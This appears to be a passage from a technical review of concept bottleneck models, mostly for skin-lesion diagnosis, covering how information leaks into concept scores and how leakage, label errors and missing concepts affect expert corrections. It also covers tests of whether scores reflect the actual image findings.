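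### Do leakage scores predict how a model responds to corrections?

Diagnostic accuracy is a poor guide to leakage. Two models on synthetic tabular data had accuracies of 0.990 and 0.991 before any correction, but their $S_{\text{int}}$ values (the accuracy lost relative to a head trained on the true concepts) were 0.000 and 0.301. Two models trained on images of simple shapes were both 96.5% accurate, but their $S_{\text{int}}$ values were 0.000 and 0.139. The concepts-task and interconcept scores correctly identified the leakier model in each pair, while the oracle impurity score was too variable to separate them.

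Parisini and colleagues then trained many models with probabilities or logits and correlated each leakage measure with $S_{\text{int}}$. A positive correlation means that models with more measured leakage lost more accuracy after correction. The medical data came from HAM10000, a collection of dermoscopy images, with 18 concepts and a diagnosis of benign or malignant. Four of the eight datasets gave these correlations:

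| Data | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |
| Bird photographs | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Synthetic tabular data | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Synthetic 3D shapes | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The concepts-task score had a higher correlation than oracle impurity on all eight datasets. The paper claims the same for the interconcept score, but its table shows that oracle impurity had a slightly higher correlation than that score on three of the synthetic datasets. On the skin images, oracle impurity had essentially no relation to $S_{\text{int}}$.

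All three measures had their weakest or nearly weakest correlations on the skin images. Among the skin models, a linear relation with concepts-task leakage accounts for about a quarter of the variation in $S_{\text{int}}$ (the square of 0.49 is 0.24). Some of the rest may be noise, since both quantities are estimates and the test set had only about 650 images.

Some of the gap would remain even with perfect measurements. The one-concept model has a leakage score of 0.50, but its $S_{\text{int}}$ is zero because its head is 70% accurate after correction, as a new head trained on the true streak labels would be. The fall from 90% to 70% on its intervention curve is evidence of the leakage, but $S_{\text{int}}$ leaves out the starting accuracy. The leakage score, in turn, gives all 18 concepts equal weight in its average, so leakage into a concept that the head hardly uses raises the score without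 affecting the response to corrections.

The choice of models probably also strengthened the correlation. Parisini and colleagues varied the weight on concept accuracy, $\lambda$, from 0.001 to 10, which produced models with very different amounts of leakage. A hospital comparing two sensibly trained models would see a much narrower range of leakage, where the correlation may be weaker. For skin images, the concepts-task score is reasonable evidence that one training setup leaks more than another, but it can't replace an intervention test of the model itself.

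### What makes a model leak

Leakage increases when extra information in the scores helps the head predict the diagnosis, and the most direct cause is an incomplete concept set. On HAM10000, a head trained on the true values of all 18 concepts was 99.9% accurate, but one trained on only ten of them was 84.0% accurate. A jointly trained model can recover the lost accuracy by encoding the missing information in the remaining scores. Parisini and colleagues compared complete and incomplete concept sets across five datasets and three values of $\lambda$, and found more leakage with the incomplete set in 14 of the 15 comparisons. When $\lambda$ was low, accuracy with the incomplete set stayed about as high as with the complete set.

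A head that is too simple has a similar effect. Suppose a lesion is a melanoma when it has either irregular streaks or an atypical pigment network, but not both. No linear head can represent this rule with one weight per concept. Joint training can get around this by making the streak score depend on whether the pigment network is atypical, so that a weighted sum gives the right answer. When Parisini and colleagues gave linear heads tasks that needed a nonlinear rule, leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons, and high concept supervision was generally not enough to prevent it. A linear head's weights are less informative if the meaning of the scores they multiply has changed.

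Logit models also leaked more than probability models, even at the best values of $\lambda$, and raising $\lambda$ helped them less. Parisini and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between a yes-or-no label and an unbounded score, which leaves a lot of room for other information.

### Why a good intervention curve does not rule leakage out

In an ordinary bottleneck, correcting a concept overwrites its score and removes any information that had leaked into it. In a concept embedding model, the correction only selects the concept's "present" or "absent" vector, which may also contain evidence of melanoma unrelated to that concept. Training optimizes the two vectors to predict the concept together, but does not limit what else they contain. Earlier researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts used to classify birds, and the accuracy of these models hardly changed. Parisini and colleagues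 cite this result as evidence that the accuracy depends largely on leaked information.

Developers also train these models with random corrections, so the head learns to diagnose from the vectors that corrections select. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues extend this in IntCEM, their concept embedding model that chooses the next concept to correct. Each training step works as follows:

1. Correct a random quarter of the concepts, on average.
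2. Make several further corrections, chosen by the model's own rule.
3. Compute the diagnostic loss before and after the further corrections, and give the later loss more weight.

The extra weight is $1.1^T$ for $T$ further corrections, so a wrong diagnosis after six corrections is penalized about 1.8 times as heavily as one at the start. This procedure does not reward the model for keeping other information out of the vectors.

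The results on bird photographs with only a quarter of the concept groups show what this can lead to. Corrections went in random order, and the last column is the accuracy when every available concept had its true value:

| Model | Oracle impurity | Accuracy before | Accuracy with all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntCEM | 0.39 | 70% to 75%, depending on settings | 96.5% |
| Concept embedding model | 0.42 | 75.5% | 91.5% |
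| Joint bottleneck, probabilities | 0.28 | 59.7% | 76.7% |
| Joint bottleneck, logits | 0.30 | 68.4% | 65.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | not measured | 44.8% | 69.5% |

All five models received the same true concept values, yet the ordinary bottlenecks reached at most 77% accuracy. When Parisini and colleagues trained a small neural network on the true values of 22 bird concepts, it reached 83.6%. IntCEM's 96.5% is well above what these concepts seem able to support, so much of its accuracy after correction must come from other information in the vectors. A reader who saw only the intervention curve would conclude that IntCEM used the named concepts best.

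IntCEM leaked more than the ordinary concept embedding model on four of the five datasets, all except this bird dataset, as measured by oracle impurity. The problems with oracle impurity make these rankings uncertain, but the argument from accuracy does not depend on that measure. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues themselves suggest that IntCEM responds so well to corrections partly because it exploits leakage.

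Deliberately wrong corrections would not expose the problem either. IntCEM's accuracy dropped sharply after just a few of them, while the ordinary concept embedding model was somewhat less affected. IntCEM would therefore pass a test that requires accuracy to rise with right corrections and fall with wrong ones. Such a test shows that the model responds to the concept values, but not that the named concepts account for its diagnoses.

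Training with corrections can also affect which vector carries the extra information. For a lesion with a veil, a correction always selects the "present" vector, so training may put more evidence about the diagnosis there than in the "absent" vector. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They found it in concept embedding models trained on synthetic tabular data and on a bird dataset, but not on HAM10000 or the two synthetic image datasets. Alignment leakage would make a correction look more useful than the finding itself, because confirming the veil also gives the head a vector with more evidence about the diagnosis.

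When Parisini and colleagues strengthened concept supervision in these models, leakage in the concept probabilities fell, but the vectors contained more information about other concepts. The head uses these vectors, while a doctor sees the probabilities. Some concept embedding models with severe leakage had an $S_{\text{int}}$ of zero.

### Remedies and their costs

Parisini and colleagues recommend training several heads on the experts' concept labels before building a model. If even a flexible head can't predict the diagnosis well, the concept set is probably incomplete, and the developers must add concepts or accept either lower accuracy or leakage. If a linear head does much worse than a flexible one, the linear head's simplicity is likely to cause leakage.

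**Binary scores.** Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the decimal places that carry the hidden signal. In the one-concept example, 0.93 and 0.88 both become 1, and accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. Rounding also discards real uncertainty about the concept, since 0.51 and 0.99 become the same score. Binary scores can still carry information about the diagnosis through their errors, for example if the encoder falsely detects streaks more often in melanomas than in harmless moles.

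**Independent training** trains the head only on the experts' labels, so the head cannot learn that 0.93 and 0.88 mean different diagnoses. If its weight for streaks is 2, the gap between the two scores changes the melanoma logit by only 0.1, compared with 2.5 in the leaky head. Accuracy can be much lower, however, when concepts are missing. On bird photographs with 22 concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga reports an accuracy of 47.6% for an independent model and 73.3% for one with 500 additional unnamed numbers, and argues that some leakage is harmless for this reason. Sequential training does not give the same protection, because the head trains on the encoder's scores and can exploit any information they contain. The same applies to many models that score concepts with a vision-language model and then fit a head to those scores.

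**Stronger concept supervision.** Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage in the ordinary bottlenecks that Parisini and colleagues tested, but never to zero when scores were probabilities or logits. Above about 10, training began to give the diagnosis too little weight. On synthetic tabular data, only three of five training runs exceeded 90% accuracy at each of the highest values, and leakage rose again on the 3D shapes. The best range depends on the dataset and the type of score, so developers have to search for it.

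Almudévar and colleagues limit what each score can carry by adding the missing term to the training objective. It penalizes any information a score contains about the image beyond the concept's true value. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty amounts to a squared distance between the encoder's output and a fixed target, which is 3 if the finding is present and −3 if it is absent. Scores of 0.93 and 0.88 correspond to logits of 2.59 and 1.99, so their squared distances from 3 are 0.17 and 1.02. Reducing the penalty moves both logits toward 3 and closes the gap between them. The encoder also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which would obscure a gap of 0.6. Experts who correct a concept can insert its fixed target, so they don't need the percentile rule. But the penalty can't supply missing concepts, so it should reduce accuracy wherever a model had relied on leakage to replace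 them.

**A penalty on leakage about the diagnosis.** Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a model called f-CBM with a version of the concepts-task score as part of the loss:

$$L_{\text{leak}} = \left[\frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right]^2$$

The square also penalizes a score that reveals less about the diagnosis than the true concept does. For the one-concept model, the penalty is 0.25, and it falls to zero if the encoder gives all lesions with streaks the same score. Mutual information calculated from counts provides no gradient for adjusting the scores, so the researchers estimate it with smooth curves. They phase in the penalty to let the encoder learn the concepts first. They also replace the linear head with one that learns a curve for each concept, so that training encourages leakage less.

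One of the test datasets consists of news articles with images, to be classified as Sports, Music, Food or Technology. Early in training, the scores for the concept "athletic performance" differed clearly between Food, Music and Technology, although the concept should hardly matter for any of them. Later, the three score distributions had nearly merged. In a separate comparison, the penalty reduced concepts-task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. Interconcept leakage also fell, although the penalty does not target it.

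The next table compares f-CBM with two other concept models and an ordinary network, all built on the same large vision-language model. CT-CBM uses a residual pathway during training to absorb information that the concepts lack, then removes it. The bird task had only 15 species.

| Model | News accuracy | News leakage | Bird accuracy | Bird leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.5% | n/a | 95.8% | n/a |
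| CT-CBM | 98.5% | 0.281 | 77.8% | 0.065 |
| Independent bottleneck | 97.9% | 0.025 | 72.3% | 0.025 |
| f-CBM | 98.2% | 0.004 | 85.3% | 0.045 |

On the news data, f-CBM had the least leakage, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the birds, it was 13 points more accurate than the independent bottleneck, but it leaked more and was 10 points less accurate than the ordinary network. Moreau and colleagues say f-CBM has by far the lowest leakage on every dataset and with both sizes of vision-language model, but the bird results contradict this. f-CBM would also be expected to get low leakage scores because it is trained to minimize nearly the same quantity.

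Correcting concept scores is a more independent check. On the news data, f-CBM was the only model whose accuracy rose consistently as the researchers replaced more concept scores with their reference values. CT-CBM's accuracy fell, as expected if its head relied on information that the corrections erased. The independent bottleneck had low leakage, but its accuracy rose at first, then leveled off and declined slightly, so leakage doesn't seem to explain every poor response to corrections.

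The result is hard to apply to medicine. Moreau and colleagues tested no medical images, and the result comes from one dataset on which the models were already about 98% accurate, so corrections could improve little. The concepts came from a language model, and other AI models computed the reference values, which were similarity scores. A correction in this test therefore brought the model closer to another model's output, whereas a dermatologist who corrects a streak score supplies a judgment about the lesion.

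## When a correct correction makes the diagnosis worse

Leakage can make accuracy fall after an expert corrects a concept, but a correct correction can also do harm in a model without leakage. Suppose the lesion in the worked example, which has a veil, irregular streaks and a normal network, is a melanoma. If a dermatologist corrects only the network, the melanoma probability falls from 0.574 to 0.401, and the model misses it at a cutoff of 0.5.

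Before the correction, two errors had partly canceled out. The network score was too high (0.7 instead of 0), which added 0.7 to the melanoma logit, and the streak score was too low (0.2 instead of 1), which took away 1.6. Correcting the network removed the error that favored the right diagnosis and left the other one in place. The result depends on which concepts the dermatologist corrects:

| Concepts corrected | Melanoma probability |
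|---|---|
| None | 0.574 |
| Veil | 0.646 |
| Streaks | 0.870 |
| Network | 0.401 |
| Veil and streaks | 0.900 |
| Veil and network | 0.475 |
| Streaks and network | 0.769 |
| All three | 0.818 |

The three concepts can be corrected in six different orders. All six end at 0.818, but three of the orders pass through a state that is worse than the starting point.

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that improving one machine-learning model can also make a larger system worse, even after engineers retrain the models that use its output. One example was a system that detects cars and pedestrians from stereo images.

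### Partial and full correction

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define intervention harm as the average rise in diagnostic loss after someone sets a group of concepts $S$ to their true values:

$$\eta(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y(f(\tilde{c}^{(S)}, r), y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y(f(\hat{c}, r), y)\big]$$

Here $\tilde{c}^{(S)}$ contains the true values for the concepts in $S$ and the encoder's scores for the rest. If the model has a residual pathway, its unnamed numbers $r$ stay the same. A positive $\eta(S)$ means the correction does harm on average. For a fixed $S$, $\eta(S)$ is Laguna and colleagues' intervenability with the sign reversed.

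Harm is partial if $S$ leaves out at least one concept, and full if $S$ contains all of them. For the example lesion, correcting only the network raises the logarithmic loss by 0.359, as in the intervenability example, but correcting all three concepts lowers it by 0.353. A model can therefore show partial harm without full harm. Partial harm matters more in a clinic, where clinicians rarely correct every concept.

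Because $\eta(S)$ is an average over patients, a correction can harm one patient and still count as safe. If the encoder often overrates the pigment network in harmless moles, correcting it will prevent many false alarms, which may outweigh the missed melanoma in the average.

In any model that treats findings as uncertain evidence, correcting a finding will sometimes make an individual patient's diagnosis worse, because a true finding can point to the wrong diagnosis. Once the dermatologist has corrected the veil and the streaks, the melanoma probability is 0.900, and correcting the pigment network still lowers it to 0.818. No other concept errors remain to explain the drop. The probability falls because a normal pigment network is evidence against melanoma in this head, and this melanoma has one.

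### When findings are missing

A concept set is incomplete if knowing the true value of every concept is not always enough to determine the diagnosis. Shin and colleagues studied this by generating synthetic data with 100 classes described by 100 yes-or-no concepts, then removing some concepts from the model at random. Correcting all the concepts that remained in the model brought the error down to zero when none were hidden, but only to about 13% when half were.

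The dataset's design explains this figure. The classes came in pairs, and the two classes in each pair differed in only two concepts. If both concepts are hidden, the model can only guess between the two classes. The chance that both are among the 50 hidden concepts is $\frac{50}{100} \times \frac{49}{99}$, or about 25%. Half of the guesses will be wrong, which gives an error of about 12%. Missing concepts therefore account for nearly all of the remaining error, without any leakage.

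Missing concepts alone make a curve level off too early. If the curve ends below its starting point, the model usually relied on a substitute for the missing information that stops working after the correction, such as a signal leaked in the decimal places of a score or a residual pathway.

### Can extra information be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga, who regards some leakage as necessary when the concept set is incomplete, calls it benign if it meets two conditions. For a model with one residual pathway, Verghese and colleagues write them as

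$$\text{sufficiency:}\quad I(y; r \mid c) \approx I(y; x \mid c)$$

$$\text{localization:}\quad I(y; \hat{c}_i \mid r, \hat{c}_{-i}) \approx I(y; c_i \mid c_{-i})$$

The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows", and $c_{-i}$ stands for all concepts except $i$. Sufficiency requires the unnamed numbers to contain everything the image reveals about the diagnosis beyond the true concepts. Localization requires each concept score to add as much information about the diagnosis as the true concept would. A residual pathway that encodes the bluish haze of a veil would violate localization, because the veil score would add little that the head couldn't already get from $r$.

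To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective, the diagnostic loss after all concepts are set to their true values. He proves that minimizing this term maximizes sufficiency, provided that corrections don't change the residual numbers and the head is flexible enough. He has no such proof for localization, but he hypothesizes that networks tend toward simple solutions, and that keeping each concept in its own score is simpler than encoding it again somewhere else.

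The main example is the bird model with 500 unnamed numbers. For each species, the five largest weights in its linear head were compared with those in the head of an independent bottleneck. On average, 4.31 of the five were on the same concepts, almost as many as for two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starts (4.45). Without the added loss, the average was only 2.01. This is evidence that the loss leads the head to use the named concepts in a conventional way. But it doesn't show how much of each prediction comes from those concepts, since 500 small weights on the unnamed numbers can add up to more than five large ones.

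### How a correction can break a hidden code

Verghese and colleagues prove that the two conditions do not prevent harm. They construct a model in which the residual pathway stores its information in a form that depends on the encoder's own score.

In a dermoscopy version of this construction, a model predicts a severity grade that adds 1 for a veil and 3 for irregular streaks, but the veil is the only concept it scores. Each finding occurs in half of all lesions, independently of the other. The residual pathway carries a single number $r$, which is 0 if the veil score and the true streak value match and 1 if they differ. The head detects streaks when $r$ differs from the veil score.

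Consider a lesion with a veil and no streaks, whose true grade is 1. If the encoder misses the veil, the veil score and the streak value are both 0, so $r$ is 0. Here is what the head computes before and after an expert corrects the veil:

| | Veil score | $r$ | Streaks, according to the head | Predicted grade | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 0 | Absent | 0 | 1 |
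| After correction | 1 | 0 | Present | 4 | 9 |

The correction fixes the veil but causes the head to get the streaks wrong. If the encoder is wrong about the veil in 5% of lesions, correcting it raises the average squared error from 0.05 to 0.45. In general, if streaks add $b$ to the grade and the encoder is wrong with probability $p$, the correction raises the average squared error by $(b^2 - 1)\,p$.

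Localization holds exactly in this model. Sufficiency falls short by 0.29 bits out of 1 when the encoder is wrong 5% of the time, and by only 0.011 bits when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. A large enough $b$ can still make the harm arbitrarily large, although $b$ would have to be about 20 to produce the same harm at the 0.1% error rate.

The proof matters less in practice than this may suggest. It relies on squared error. Measured by accuracy, the correction does no harm, because the predicted grade is wrong for the same 5% of lesions before and after. The proof also shows only that such a code is possible. Training on the loss after full correction would penalize this code directly, and it is not the kind of simple solution that Espinosa Zarlenga expects networks to learn.

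The two papers also disagree less than the proof implies. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that no property of the concept scores alone can guarantee a good response to corrections, because the response also depends on the head. He regards benign leakage as necessary but not sufficient for a model to be both accurate and responsive. He co-wrote the paper by Verghese and colleagues, which also tests whether his training loss prevents partial harm.

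### Training against partial harm

The loss after full correction puts no direct constraint on what happens when a doctor stops after two or three concepts. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss, which penalizes any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big]$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the diagnostic loss for one image after someone has corrected the concepts in $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. The average is over images and over steps chosen at random between the first correction and the last. Training on this loss updates only the head and the residual pathway, so it can't reduce the loss by distorting the concept scores.

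They tested it on 11,788 bird photographs with 312 labeled attributes. They drew 80 sets of 50 attributes that differed in how much they revealed about the species, and trained three models on each set. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders per model. The results, averaged over the 80 sets, were:

- Without either added loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the diagnostic loss by 0.0198.
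- With the loss after full correction, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the diagnostic loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful state.
- With the monotonic loss as well, 51.4% of the orders passed through a harmful state.

These percentages make the problem look larger than it was, because Verghese and colleagues counted any rise in average loss above 0.00000001 as harmful. The largest partial harm was 0.0054 on average with the first added loss and 0.0004 with both. A rise of 0.0054 means the probability given to the right species typically fell by about half a percent of its value. In the melanoma example, correcting the network cut the probability by 30%. However, the bird figures are averages over all test images, so improvements on some images could offset larger harm to others.

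Before any correction, all three kinds of model were about 78% accurate, but training with the loss after full correction raised the mean squared error of the concept scores from 0.141 to 0.156. Adding the monotonic loss lowered it to 0.146.

Harm was greater for attribute sets that revealed less about the species. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, harm after full correction and the share of harmful orders both increased with the importance of the hidden concepts. The largest partial harm did not. When neither loss was added, 84% of the orders in that experiment were harmful.

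Verghese and colleagues used no medical data, and a doctor would not choose findings at random as they did. The monotonic loss could also cause problems in medicine. In a linear head such as the one in the melanoma example, correcting the pigment network finding always counts against the right diagnosis for this lesion. The penalty for the lesion disappears only if the head stops treating an atypical network as evidence of melanoma. In practice, training would balance this lesion against others, but too much weight on the monotonic loss could teach a head to ignore useful findings. A smooth intervention curve would then partly reflect the training, as it does in other models trained on corrections, and would be weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful.

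### Does a falling curve always mean leakage?

Leakage often explains poor performance after corrections. Almudévar and colleagues found that ordinary bottlenecks sometimes made more errors as experts' labels replaced several concept scores, and that methods which limit extra information reduced the problem. On a dataset of animal photographs where all the models carried little extra information, the methods responded to corrections almost identically. But several other problems can also cause poor performance after corrections, so it does not indicate leakage with the "perfect specificity" that Parisini and colleagues claim, which would mean that it never occurs without leakage.

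**Errors that cancel out.** Suppose a model scores only streaks and an atypical network, and an encoder with binary scores sometimes mistakes one for the other. The head, which its developers trained separately on expert labels, diagnoses melanoma if either finding is present. These are 100 invented lesions:

| Lesions | Number | True streaks, network | Scores for streaks, network |
|---|---|---|---|
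| Melanomas with streaks | 10 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Melanomas with streaks | 10 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Melanomas with an atypical network | 10 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Melanomas with an atypical network | 10 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Harmless moles | 60 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Before any correction, the model diagnoses every lesion correctly. If experts correct only the network concept, ten melanomas with streaks are left with no findings, and accuracy falls to 90%. Correcting only the streaks concept has the same effect on ten of the other melanomas. Correcting both concepts restores accuracy to 100%.

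This model has no leakage by Parisini and colleagues' measures. Each score, like the true finding, is positive in 20 melanomas and no harmless moles, so the concepts-task leakage is zero. The two scores are also related in the same way as the true findings, so the interconcept leakage is zero. $S_{\text{int}}$ is correctly zero too, because it considers only accuracy after full correction. But a dip in the middle of a curve can occur without leakage, so the claim of perfect specificity fails for such dips.

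Missing concepts were enough to keep the error near 13% in Shin and colleagues' synthetic data; leakage was not needed. $S_{\text{int}}$ handles this case well too, because it compares the model with a new head trained on the same incomplete set of true concepts.

An expert's correction may be wrong. The bird experiment in which Shin and colleagues replaced unsure concepts with zeros is a clear example, because the encoder had made no errors to correct. They also repeated the bird experiment using the original, noisy labels for each photograph instead of giving all birds of a species the same labels. Corrections in random order no longer reduced the error. Even when they corrected the encoder's worst mistakes first, the error started to rise after about ten corrections.

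Their explanation of why shared labels help also shows that the most accurate correction is not always the most useful. Most black terns have black underparts, but a few have white ones. For those few, the false label "black" helps the model name the right species, while the true label "white" can mislead it.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) isolates the effect of label errors with synthetic images of robots, for which the true concepts are known. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary bottleneck when the corrections came from three different sources:

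| Source of corrections | None | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 83.9% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Expert | 83.9% | 89.8% | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 84.7% | 85.1% | 87.5% |

The model was the same in each row, so the gap of almost 7 points between full correction with true values and full correction by the expert must come from the labels. Mistakes in the training labels matter too. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), noisier concept annotations made corrections less effective and lowered the accuracy reached after full correction, under all six rules for choosing which concepts to correct. Chest X-ray labels that software extracts from radiologists' reports carry the same risk.

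A head trained on the encoder's concept scores may not suit the true concept values. If the encoder is bad at scoring the pigment network, the head will learn to give that concept little weight. When an expert later supplies the true value, it has little effect on the diagnosis, so the model does worse than a new head trained on expert labels. $S_{\text{int}}$ is then positive without any leakage.

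A head can also have the wrong mathematical form. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) tested models on noisy inputs from four datasets where the rule connecting concepts to the answer was known. Models whose heads matched the rule recovered their performance when given the true concepts.

A narrower version of Parisini and colleagues' claim does hold. Suppose a strict bottleneck has the best possible head for the true concepts and the expert's labels are right. If accuracy is still lower after full correction than before any correction, then either the drop is due to sampling error or the original scores contained information about the diagnosis that the true concepts do not. In real studies, researchers seldom know that the head and labels meet these conditions. Shin and colleagues saw errors rise after corrections on SkinCon, a set of skin images, and suggested both limited concepts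 and leakage as possible reasons.

### Telling the causes apart

The most useful extra measurement separates corrections that confirm a score from those that reverse it. A correction from 0.93 to 1 confirms that streaks are present, while one from 0.2 to 1 reverses the encoder's prediction. Where errors cancel out, only reversals can make the diagnosis worse, since a confirmed score contained no error. Where there is leakage, confirmations can make it worse too, because replacing 0.93 with 1 removes the information carried by the exact score.

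The table applies this test to the leaky one-concept model from the discussion of leakage and to the model that mixes up streaks and networks:

| Corrections | Accuracy of leaky model | Accuracy of model that mixes up findings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 100% |
| Confirmations only | 70% | 100% |
| Reversals of one concept only | 90% | 90% |
| All | 70% | 100% |

Confirmations could also lower accuracy because the head was not trained on values of exactly 0 and 1. To check this, researchers can replace each confirmed score with the encoder's average score for lesions that have the finding. In the leaky model this average is 0.91, which is within the range the head was trained on, but using it removes the difference between 0.93 and 0.88. Accuracy still falls to 70%, so leakage is the cause. If accuracy had stayed at 90%, the cause would have been the unfamiliar values.

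If reversals cause the drop in accuracy, the next step is to correct all the wrong concept scores on each image together. If accuracy then recovers, as it does in the model that mixes up findings, the errors had been canceling out. If it stays low, the problem may lie in the labels or the head.

To check for missing concepts, researchers can train a flexible head on the expert labels alone and test it on the true concepts to estimate the best accuracy the concept set allows. If the intervention curve levels off at that accuracy, better corrections won't help, and the developers need more concepts. If the curve ends well below that accuracy, the model's own head isn't making full use of the true concepts.

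A second expert can check for wrong labels by relabeling a sample of the reversed concepts without seeing the diagnosis or the first expert's answer. The researchers then rerun the head with the labels both experts agree on. This check should come first because every other measurement here depends on the first expert's labels being correct.

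## Whether a concept score reflects the finding in the image

Removal, correction and leakage tests all use the encoder's scores without checking what in the image produced them. Two encoders that give the same scores on the test images therefore get the same results on these tests, even if one responds to the finding and the other to something that appears alongside it.

Suppose dermatologists at one hospital place a ruler beside a lesion whenever they see irregular streaks, and all the test images come from that hospital. An encoder that outputs 0.95 for streaks when a ruler is in the frame and 0.05 otherwise would detect streaks perfectly in these images. Its leakage scores would be zero because the streak score contains no information beyond the true label. Removals, corrections and corruptions would have their usual effects because the head works correctly.

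For example, cropping the ruler out of a photograph of a lesion with streaks might lower the streak score from 0.95 to 0.05. If the veil score stays at 0.8 and the network score at 0.7, the melanoma probability from the head in the earlier examples (weights of 1.5 for veil, 2 for streaks and 1 for network, and a constant of −2) falls from 0.858 to 0.500, although the streaks are still there.

Researchers can test whether a model's score for streaks reflects the streaks or a ruler in the image. They don't need to edit any images if the dataset contains both lesions with streaks but no ruler and lesions with a ruler but no streaks. If streaks and rulers always occur together, researchers have to edit the images.

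### A heart model with impossible volumes

A heart ultrasound model shows how little a concept score needs to resemble its finding for the final output to be right. Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber expels with each beat:

$$EF = 100 \cdot \frac{V_{ED} - V_{ES}}{V_{ED}}$$

where $V_{ED}$ is the chamber's volume when full and $V_{ES}$ its volume after contraction. Han and Kim (2026), in *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode*, trained a model to predict the two volumes from video and calculate the ejection fraction from them. Its average error on 1,276 test studies was 6.89 percentage points, against 7.13 for a version without the concept layer. However, its predictions for the full chamber all lay between 1.6 and 2.0 milliliters, when the true average was 91.6.

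This happens because multiplying both volumes by the same number leaves the ejection fraction unchanged, so training on ejection fraction alone does not penalize volumes at the wrong scale. When Han and Kim also penalized errors in milliliters, the average error in the full chamber's volume fell from 89.8 to 25.8 milliliters, and the error in ejection fraction rose by 0.4 points.

A hypothetical patient with volumes of 100 and 40 milliliters has an ejection fraction of 60%. A model that outputs 1.8 and 0.72 for these volumes also gives 60%. Correcting both volumes leaves the result unchanged, so a test that corrects all concepts misses the fault. Correcting only the full volume changes the result to 99.3%. Comparing the scores with measurements in milliliters also reveals the fault, although the ruler model would pass the equivalent comparison.

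### Masking part of the image

To find out what sets a score, an experimenter can cover part of the image and run the encoder again. Let $M_i$ be the region that contains finding $i$. Two quantities matter:

$$\text{drop}_i = g_i(x) - g_i(x \text{ with } M_i \text{ covered}), \qquad \text{drift}_i = \big|g_i(x) - g_i(x \text{ with all but } M_i \text{ covered})\big|$$

A streak score that reflects the streaks has a large drop and a small drift. In the ruler model, the drop is zero and the drift is 0.90.

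*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) studied whether concept predictions depend only on the relevant features, a property called locality. Standard concept bottleneck models generally lacked it. The paper recommends large datasets with varied combinations of concepts, because an encoder can't learn to separate two findings that always appear together.

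In one example from *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2026), covering the relevant parts of a hummingbird raised a bird model's scores for several affected concepts instead of lowering them. Two of the four concepts displayed became wrong, but the model still named the species correctly, so a reader who checked only the species would have missed the problem.

Masking a lesion with a black patch may change the score simply because the training images contain nothing like the patch, and a patch cut to the lesion's shape still reveals its outline. Covering a random area of the same size gives a baseline for the effect of masking itself. Some findings also depend on more than one region. A radiologist judges whether a heart is enlarged by comparing it with the chest, so a correct score for that finding should change when the rest of the X-ray is masked.

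#### Masks built into the model

In *Certified, Not Explained*, Parveen and Zia (2026) built the mask into a lung-nodule model. The model divides a CT image into 64 patches and uses a learned gate to close about two-thirds of them before scoring six concepts. With the gate pattern fixed, changing the contents of the closed patches did not change the concept or malignancy scores at all in any of the 15 trained models. When they left the wrong internal path open, the largest change in a logit was between 4.1 and 6.7. The gates had almost no effect on diagnostic performance (AUC 0.8425 with them, 0.8428 without).

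This guarantee means that a ruler in a closed patch can't affect the concept score, but it holds only if the gate pattern stays the same. In an earlier version, replacing the closed patches with air and recomputing the gate reopened all of them, and the concept logits changed by 0.445 on average. The gates are also little evidence of why the model chose a patch. Gate maps from a model trained on shuffled labels were as similar to those from a normally trained model as the maps from two normally trained models were to each other.

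#### Many small disturbances

*ConceptSMILE* (2026) audits models that score three concepts in photographs of the retina: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. It perturbs each image in many ways, records how the concept scores change, and fits a second model to predict those changes from the pattern of perturbation, giving more weight to versions closer to the original image. Because the second model only approximates the first, the audit also rates each explanation on five measures, including stability and fidelity. The evaluation used 40 images, ten from each of four public datasets, which is enough to demonstrate the procedure but not to estimate how often retinal models respond to the wrong evidence.

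### Looking at the encoder's internal units

Huang and colleagues also propose a score for how the encoder organizes its evidence. A convolutional network contains many filters, units that respond to particular visual patterns. The researchers sort filters with similar activity into groups, then measure how strongly each filter $u$ correlates with the expert's label for each concept $i$, ignoring the sign. They call this $Q_{u,i}$. Group coherence measures whether the filters in a group respond mainly to the same concept:

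$$GC = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{u\in A_k}\frac{Q_{u,\phi(k)}}{\max_j Q_{u,j}}$$

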